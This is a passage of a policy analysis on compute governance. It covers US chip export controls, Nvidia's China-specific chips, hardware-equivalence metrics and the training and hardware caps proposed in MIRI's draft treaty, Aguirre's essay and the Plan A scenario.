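An H100 running at 8 bits performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. TPP measures a chip's peak processing performance, but not how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. Nvidia's products for China differed from its other chips in these respects.

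### The A800 and H800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for chips whose speed multiplied by bit length was 4,800 or more and that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, keeping the A100's processing speed but cutting its chip-to-chip connection from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with the connection cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's processing performance rating of 15,832 was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the chip needed no licence because its connection speed was below the rule's other threshold.

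Regulating connection speed was reasonable because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave processors idle. But engineers can work around some of the delay. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, it overlapped communication with calculation and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. This left fewer units for calculation, but losing access to the chips would have been a much bigger setback.

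When Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, it said that the chip met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The chip did comply with the rule as written. The bureau responded by changing the test. Export Compliance Daily quotes its explanation that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that still enabled AI work, she would control it the next day.

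The flaw was that the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits. A manufacturer facing such a rule can stay below either limit, and it will reduce whichever specification matters less to its customers. If exceeding either limit had been enough, Nvidia would have had to cut processing performance too.

### Performance density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the joint test. It dropped connection speed as a criterion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that feature. The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs.

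A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any one of these descriptions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The A800 and H800 both exceeded the first limit. The density limits dealt with another workaround, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as using a larger number of smaller chips with the combined power of one restricted chip. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would need a licence under the second description. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the limits, but the buyer would have to connect more chips to get the same performance.

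The rule also depended partly on how a company sold its product. Below a TPP of 4,800, the limits applied only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The density limits did not apply to this version because it was a gaming product.

### The H20 and the missing measure

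Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fell just short of the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the minimum in the third description. Assuming the same area as the H100, its density was about 2.9, below the fourth description's minimum of 3.2. A manufacturer can lower density by switching off part of a large chip, because the area stays the same while the performance falls.

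The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's rated performance, but its memory was faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Memory speed matters for inference because a language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token, and with few users the processor spends most of its time waiting for that data. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that amount about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the maximum number of tokens per second for a single user is about a fifth higher on the H20.

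An operator that serves many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, which makes the H100's faster processor a greater advantage. The H20 was also a poor chip for pretraining. But it could do much of the inference within reinforcement learning and leave faster chips free for the rest, and a limit on processing performance alone did not account for this use.

By then the bureau had begun to control memory in a separate category. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that a December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory. That category did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it left out the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Later that year officials agreed to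 grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

### The terms for the H200

The H200 has the H100's processing performance and even faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the formal terms on 15 January 2026. Until then the bureau had normally refused licence applications to export such chips to China. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

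Like the earlier test, this one combines two limits, but here a chip must be below both to get the easier treatment, so exceeding either one is enough to lose it. The definition of memory bandwidth is also hard to design around, because it covers any bandwidth between the processor and its memory chips, wherever those chips are located, unless it already counts as connection bandwidth.

The new limits are far above the one the H20 was designed to avoid. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The H200's TPP did not change between December and January, but the government moved the chip into a more permissive category because it had changed its policy for chips with that TPP.

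A seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero, so Nvidia could not use this route for another chip like the A800. The allowance grows with US shipments, so a company that goes from one million chips shipped in the United States to two million can raise its total exports from 500,000 to one million.

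The introduction to the official text states this limit in terms of the amount of product shipped, while the regulation itself counts aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single product, but they would differ if an exporter could pool several products. Suppose its US sales were 100,000 H200s and 100,000 chips with half the performance. A limit of half the units would allow it to export 100,000 chips, all of which could be H200s. A limit of half the aggregate TPP would allow only 75,000 H200s. The introduction's reference to "that product" suggests that each product should have its own limit, which would allow 50,000 H200s.

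The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee must test samples from every shipment before export. This testing is a stronger check than any in the laws on training compute, and it is possible because a laboratory can measure a chip directly. Testing cannot establish what the buyer will do with the chips, so the bureau relies on customer checks and a list of intended remote users for that.

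The United States imposes a separate 25 per cent tariff on imported chips that fall within either of two narrow bands. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes the bands as designed to capture the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. One band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. A slightly better chip, with the H200's processor but memory bandwidth of 5,100 GB/s, would fall outside that band and escape the tariff.

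Actual sales have also depended on Beijing. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It said in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

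### From chips sold to chips rented

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million aggregate TPP, which is about 758 H100s.

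The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites count as linked when a network lets them operate as one pooled resource, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It is less clear how the limit applies if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, because each operator would be below the limit but the customer would have 7,000 chips.

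Systems that recommend products or content are exempt if the computing power serves no other purpose. This exemption is narrower than one based on a customer's main line of business, because a shopping company would lose it by also training a language model on the same chips. The data centre's operator still has to know what its customers are running.

TPP also still doesn't measure memory bandwidth. Twelve million TPP is equal to 758 H100s or about 5,070 H20s, but the H20s together have eight times the memory bandwidth. The H20s might not count at all, because the new control applies to chips in the bureau's existing categories, and the H20's published ratings put it below them.

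### What an H100-equivalent leaves open

A hardware cap in an AI agreement would probably use H100-equivalents, which depend more on the number format than TPP does. Suppose a developer has 200,000 A100s and 100,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The B200 can perform 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. The H100 doesn't support 4-bit floating-point numbers, so the 4-bit comparison has to use its 8-bit speed. The A100 has no floating-point format shorter than 16 bits, so its speed stays at 312 trillion in all three comparisons.

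| Format | One A100 in H100-equivalents | One B200 in H100-equivalents | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.32 | 2.27 | 290,000 |
| 8-bit | 0.16 | 2.27 | 259,000 |
| 4-bit | 0.16 | 4.55 | 486,000 |

Under a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents, the developer complies if chip performance is measured at 16 or 8 bits, but exceeds the cap by 62 per cent if it is measured at 4 bits. If the developer had reported its baseline at 4 bits and later switched to 16, it could announce a 40 per cent cut without removing any chips. None of the three formats is obviously the right one, because developers have long trained models at 16 bits, DeepSeek did much of its training at 8 bits, and 4 bits is mainly useful for inference.

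Dividing each chip's TPP by the H100's 15,832 gives 290,000, the same result as comparing 16-bit speeds, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels out the extra speed at fewer bits. This makes TPP the better basis for a cap, though number formats can still distort it. Nvidia's B300 is about 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits without a matching gain at 8 or 16, so its highest TPP comes from a format that developers rarely use for training. An agreement would do best to attach a list of chips with a fixed value for each, use the same list for the baseline and all later reports, and give new chips a value before their owners can install them.

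Even a fixed list would undercount the H20 if it relied on TPP alone. One H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by TPP but 1.19 by memory bandwidth. Using TPP, a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 669,000 H20s. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, and even that would allow more than a hundred H20s. If each chip counted at the higher of its two values, the 100,000 cap would allow about 84,000 H20s.

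## A draft treaty that caps training runs: the MIRI proposal

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid companies to train models above a certain size, even if their chips allow it. Neither the laws on training compute nor the export controls do this. MIRI is an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. Its governance team published the draft in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A conference version (Scher and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same training limits.

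The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the main rules would be:

- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors can monitor it.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs neither a report nor approval.
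- Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the coalition's technical body would receive the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an official whitelist, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. The treaty would treat any unauthorised development that broke the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a violator could not argue that it had meant no harm.

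No government has adopted the draft. The MIRI proposal says the political will for it does not yet exist and describes its numbers as best guesses.

### What counts as a run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, repeated self-play, and large-scale searches for the best training settings if those searches update parameters. On a natural reading, a developer that trained fifty trial models in one search would have to count all fifty together. The EU's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum do not count discarded experiments.

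The draft treaty defines a training run by the process rather than the location, so linked work on the same parameters would still be one run if developers divided it among several sites. The definition of a chip cluster similarly covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" wherever they are.

The draft treaty is weaker on successive training runs. It defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", so each later stage is a separate run with its own limit, and the definitions contain no rule for adding the stages up. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it three times, using 8 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Every run is within its limit, but the total is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the cap. California's law and the EU's guidelines would both add these stages together.

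Inspectors could still stop the developer, because each of the four runs is above 10^22 FLOP and needs approval. But the refusal would be at their discretion, and an American inspector who refused a Chinese company's third round of post-training could not cite a rule the company had broken. It would be safer to count, for every model, all the training that anyone has given it or its earlier versions since the treaty took effect.

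The draft handles number formats better, because a developer could not lower its count by switching to shorter numbers. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers is equivalent to only 7.5 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits, but it would count as 1.5 × 10^24 and break the cap.

### Existing models, fine-tunes and distillation

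The cap applies only to new training, so anyone may keep using a model from before the treaty, whatever its size. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had published the parameters. Nobody can withdraw a published model, but governments can try to prevent large changes to it. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP.

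That limit is the same for every model, unlike the EU's relative limit of a third. It equals about 3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and well under 1 per cent of any of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5. Training within the limit can still change a model substantially. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they had during pretraining, turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 took 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. On the same assumption, R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10^23, but the true figure was probably lower and may have been within the limit. So the draft could have allowed the training that turned an ordinary language model into one of the best-known reasoning models, if the inspectors approved it.

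The starting date matters as much as it did for the CFE Treaty, when the Soviet army moved tanks before signing. A developer that finished a run of 10^27 FLOP the day before the treaty took effect could keep the model and use it indefinitely. Developers would therefore have good reason to hurry during the negotiations. The draft also doesn't specify whether a half-trained model counts as "created before" the treaty. A cutoff date early in the talks, with a list of the models that existed then, would reduce the incentive to rush.

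The definitions do not mention distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Producing those answers does not change any model's parameters, so the teacher's compute seems to fall outside the student's training run. A developer could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a student on answers from an older model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Inspectors would see those answers in the training data, and the technical body could leave distillation off the whitelist. But the FLOP cap alone would not prevent distillation, so a cap that allows old models to stay in use needs an explicit rule for new models trained on their answers.

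The technical body may also authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless the coalition's Executive Council vetoes them. These exemptions carry the same risk as the safety exemption that Casper and colleagues proposed, since a general model can be useful in medicine too. Under the draft treaty, however, an outside body would decide whether to allow a run before it began.

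### Sixteen chips for four years

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. The draft defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. Sets at or below that size may stay outside the monitored facilities. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so a third in the same building would exceed it. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

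The time that a small cluster needs to reach a training limit is

$$t = \frac{F}{n \times r \times u}$$

where F is the limit in FLOP, n the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Sixteen H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 50 per cent, perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily train a model at the lower threshold, but would need years to reach the upper one.

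Scher and colleagues give half those times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The times differ because the draft's training limit counts FLOP in the format the developer uses, while its chip limit uses total processing performance, a measure from American export controls that stays the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers. Seven of Nvidia's B200 chips have a combined rating of 252,000, just below the 253,440 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. At 50 per cent of peak speed, they would take the following times.

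| Number format | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit | 4 days | 1 year |

The last row overstates what a small cluster could do today, because developers rarely train at 4 bits. But the four-year margin would shrink if they learned to do it well.

MIRI chose 16 chips partly because hardly any private individuals own that many, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, since finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult. MIRI also considers a limit of eight, which would double all the times above. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that even clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

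Larger hidden clusters would be a more serious problem. A secret site with 1,000 H100s running at 50 per cent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Going by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would be a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably identify. The four-year figure applies only if the governments find nearly all the larger sites.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and data make a fixed cap on training compute more permissive every year. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor g every year, then a cap C has this value after t years, measured by the methods of the first year:

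$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{t}$$

MIRI takes its value for g from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. MIRI adds that recent data seem to show a much faster trend, but it gives no figure. The table uses 3, and also 6 to show the effect of a rate twice as high.

| Years after the start | Effective value of a 10^24 cap at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | Cap needed to stand still at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
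|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years, the cap allows 27 times as much effective compute at the lower rate and 216 times as much at the higher one. At the higher rate, a developer could then train a model equivalent to one that took 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, without anyone breaking or amending the treaty. That amount of compute is within the range of Epoch AI's hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5.

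The limit on chips also weakens. Sixteen H100s that once needed four years to train a model at the cap could train an equally capable one in 54 days after three years of progress at the lower rate of 3 times a year, or in less than a week at the higher rate. To make that training take four years again at the lower rate, governments would have to monitor every cluster larger than 0.6 of an H100. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

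These calculations assume steady progress, but some improvements come suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery during the treaty could make the cap far too high before the technical body noticed.

The cap also starts to loosen before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined that governments would need one to two years to bring the agreement into force. At the lower rate of progress, the cap would by then be effectively three to nine times as loose as when it was drafted. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 times as much compute as the cap would allow. After little more than a year of progress at that rate, a developer could train an equally good model within the cap.

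### Lowering the cap and restricting research

One of the draft's remedies is to lower the thresholds. The technical body can test models from monitored runs and compare their abilities with the compute used to train them, to find out how far the methods have advanced. If it judges that waiting would create a security risk, its director-general can change the thresholds immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the Executive Council has to approve the change, and each member has a veto. The council would at first consist of the United States and China.

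Scher and colleagues regard the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does prevent either government from raising the cap alone, but a fixed FLOP cap becomes more permissive every year, so a government that wanted a looser treaty would only have to veto a lower cap. The draft could reverse this default by cutting the cap to a third of its previous level each year unless both governments agreed to suspend the cut. The pace could then be adjusted based on technical tests.

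Such a schedule could not continue for long. At 6 times a year, the upper threshold would have to fall below the present lower one within three years, and inspectors would be examining runs that anyone with 16 chips can complete in a week. That is why the draft also restricts research. It covers:

- training methods that would make general AI systems much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute they need
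- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- better ways of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it does not make general systems more capable. The technical body would divide restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work that could continue under monitoring. Inspectors could also use the whitelist to detect forbidden research, because a new algorithm in the code of a monitored run would suggest that someone had done such research. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be checked this way.

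The MIRI proposal calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary. It is hard to limit capability for long without such restrictions, because developers improve models both by using more compute and by using it more efficiently, and a limit on only one leaves the other open. The proposal says the halt might have to last decades, so even a fairly successful research ban could be too weak. If a ban slowed efficiency gains from 3 times a year to 1.5 times, then after three years the compute allowed under the cap would be as effective as 3.4 times that amount was at the start. After ten years, it would be as effective as 58 times that amount.

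Verification would depend more on people than on machines. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Intelligence agencies could probably notice a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people developing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

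The research restrictions are the most important part of the draft and the hardest to verify. An inspector can compare a declared FLOP total with the chips in a building, but can't tell whether an idea has "significantly" increased capability until someone has tested it.

### A cap below models already in use

An obvious objection is that the cap is too low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would ban training either model, though people have used both without any catastrophe. A run at the cap costs only around a million dollars, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers. If far larger models have proved safe enough to sell, it is unclear what the world gains by banning smaller ones.

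MIRI agrees that today's models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it, but says that nobody knows how much compute would produce one that is. Developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but those forecasts assume fixed algorithms and data, and nobody can reliably convert prediction error into a list of dangerous abilities. MIRI compares this to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake. It adds that developers will make progress before a treaty starts, so a cap that looks strict now will be looser by then.

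MIRI distinguishes two aims that would lead to different caps. Someone worried about lost jobs might want no model ever to surpass today's best. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and expects the dangerous level to be above today's best models. It still recommends staying below those models because it cannot tell how far above them the danger begins.

The reply is a good reason for a margin, but it does not establish where to set the cap, since the same uncertainty would support 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI accepts this and says it is not attached to its figures. A firmer argument for a low cap is that the old models would remain available, so the world would keep most of what it already gets from AI and give up improvements.

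That concession also limits what the treaty would reduce. On the first day, no model would become weaker and no chip would have to stop running. A company could move all its chips from training to running old models, and its total compute would stay the same or grow. The draft would count as a reduction in new training and, if the research ban succeeded, as a limit on future capability, but it would not necessarily reduce the use of compute. The MIRI proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and START I as precedents for a cap below existing levels. Those treaties made states scrap ships and remove warheads they already had, whereas the draft lets developers keep every model.

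Scher and colleagues accept this only while using the old models is harmless. They write that if a model can already cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, with more intrusive inspections. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not clearly have such abilities. Every stronger model that developers finish before a treaty takes effect makes that judgement harder to rely on.

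### Aguirre's caps on training and running

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop new runs that might exceed the training cap. It would then set up a register of large runs and negotiate an international agreement, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. A new agency could later lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms.

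| | MIRI draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10^24 FLOP per run | 10^27 FLOP per model |
| Reporting begins | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | Separate run, up to 10^23 FLOP | Added to the original model's total |
| Teacher models | Not in the definitions | Counted, including their training |
| Discarded trials | Counted in a large-scale search | Left out if people discard them |
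| Running a model | No cap | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Extra control of chip clusters | Above 16 H100-equivalents | From 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times as high as MIRI's. It was above Epoch AI's highest estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, so it would have left much of the field unaffected when he proposed it. His chip threshold is also higher, though it leaves a wider margin below the training cap. A cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s running at 50 per cent of peak speed would take less than eight months to reach his reporting threshold but 63 years to reach the cap. Algorithmic progress would loosen the cap at the same rate as MIRI's. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years to have the same effect.

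His counting rule is much wider. He starts from a model's output and works back through every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and the models that supplied training material. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no influence, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. The three rounds of post-training in the earlier example would add to the total, and a student model's total would include its teacher's compute.

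The rule has two exceptions that depend on human involvement. Tracing stops once a person has significantly changed the material, so a developer could have staff edit a teacher model's answers and argue that the teacher no longer counts. Aguirre also excludes trial models that people discard on their own judgement. This exclusion could be large, because experiments take up most of the spending at the companies that Denain and Wu studied. An agreement would have to define a significant change and require records of who discarded each trial model and why.

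Aguirre's second limit caps running speed, which MIRI's FLOP limits do not restrict. A developer that could not train a larger model might run an existing one faster or use more computation on each problem, and at some point it would reach this cap. Aguirre defines the speed as the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs. If many copies of a model worked on one problem and used one another's results, their combined compute would count.

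It is less clear how the cap applies when a company serves millions of unrelated customers. Aguirre approximates the speed of a steadily running model as the total speed of the cluster it runs on. If the half of OpenAI's chips that was not doing research and development at the end of 2025 had run a single model at full speed, it would have reached about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than eight times the cap. If each conversation were counted separately, the same service would have been far below the cap. A cap on running speed therefore has to specify whether answers to different customers belong to one series.

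## Two draft treaties on hardware: chips in storage, idle or moved to other work

Unlike caps on training and running AI models, which limit what chips do, a cap on hardware limits the chips themselves, so the parties have to agree which chips count. A country may own chips that are in storage, or switched on but idle. It may also rent chips in another country, or have ordered chips that haven't been made yet.

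Suppose a party to an agreement starts with 100,000 H100s, all in use. Over the next year it unplugs 40,000 and buys 20,000 that it never installs, so it now runs 60,000 and keeps another 60,000 in a warehouse. It uses 40 per cent fewer of its own chips than before but owns 20 per cent more. It has also begun renting 30,000 chips abroad and has ordered 50,000 more.

| What the rule counts | Year one | Year two | Change |
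|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips in use | 100,000 | 60,000 | −40% |
| All chips in use, including rented ones | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| Chips owned | 100,000 | 120,000 | +20% |
| Chips owned or rented | 100,000 | 150,000 | +50% |
| Chips owned, rented or on order | 100,000 | 200,000 | +100% |

Leaving the rented chips aside, the 40 per cent cut is a real reduction while it lasts. With chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 289 days on 100,000 H100s and 482 days on 60,000. But if the agreement ended and the party installed everything it owned, the same run would take 241 days, which is faster than before the agreement. Limited electricity might delay this for a while. The old site had power for 100,000 chips and would need another 20 megawatts for the remaining 20,000, at roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips. If the party also gave up part of its grid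 connection, the cut would take longer to reverse.

Counting chips in use doesn't show how much computing they do. If the original 100,000 chips were busy half the time, they did 50,000 chip-years of computing in a year. If the remaining 60,000 were busy 90 per cent of the time, they would do 54,000. The party would have cut its chips in use by 40 per cent and done 8 per cent more computing.

An agreement also has to settle which country a rented chip counts toward. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, the chip could be assigned to any of the three countries. Counting it only for the owner would let the Chinese company expand by renting, while counting it only for the user would let the American company build up a large stock of chips and take them back when the contracts end. It is safer to count the chip for both companies, recording owned and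 rented chips separately and setting a limit on each.

### Stored chips under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would cover the warehouse, because its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities applies to any set of AI chips, connected or not. On a natural reading, the party would have to keep its 60,000 stored chips in a monitored facility.

To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports from owners, data on power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a suspicious site. They would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them past monitoring. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would have continuing physical access to check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones.

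Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of registering only new chips and letting the old ones become a negligible part of the total, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips and not on their share. If 10,000 H100s stay hidden while the world's stock grows from one million to ten million, the hidden share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but at half their peak speed those chips could still complete a run at the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Voluntary registration would not be enough either, since Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Remote technical checks have a similar weakness, because an owner can decline to install the firmware these checks need.

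The draft restricts what countries may do with their chips but not how many they have. The invented party could own 120,000 chips, or ten times as many, as long as it kept them in monitored facilities. Letting countries keep their chips shortens the warning if one abandons the treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

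Disposal still needs a strict rule. Chips fail, and owners have to be able to take them off the register. But if a party could declare 5,000 working chips broken each year without showing them to anyone, it could assemble a secret cluster of 20,000 in four years. A procedure like START I's for missile canisters would prevent this, if inspectors also checked each chip's serial number.

### Plan A: declare the chips, then build more

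The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), usually called Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, a non-profit research group, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

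In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a sequence that begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, while existing models keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require the leading companies to publish their algorithms.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the scenario's hardware measures. The two governments would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres too large to hide. They would then move these chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5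 per cent of existing chips.

That leaves 1.5 per cent, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. Astral Codex Ten at one point applies it to China's own chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, cites a different estimate, that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. In the scenario, China holds about 8 per cent of the world's compute before the deal, so 1.5 per cent of its chips would be 0.12 per cent of the world total, about a quarter of the second estimate. The two estimates fit together better if the 1.5 per cent is a share of all the world's chips and China could get a third of that 1.5 per cent. Neither estimate is firm, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and reports that team members had different intuitions.

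Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a hidden 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A sudden discovery could shorten that. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading developers use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them.

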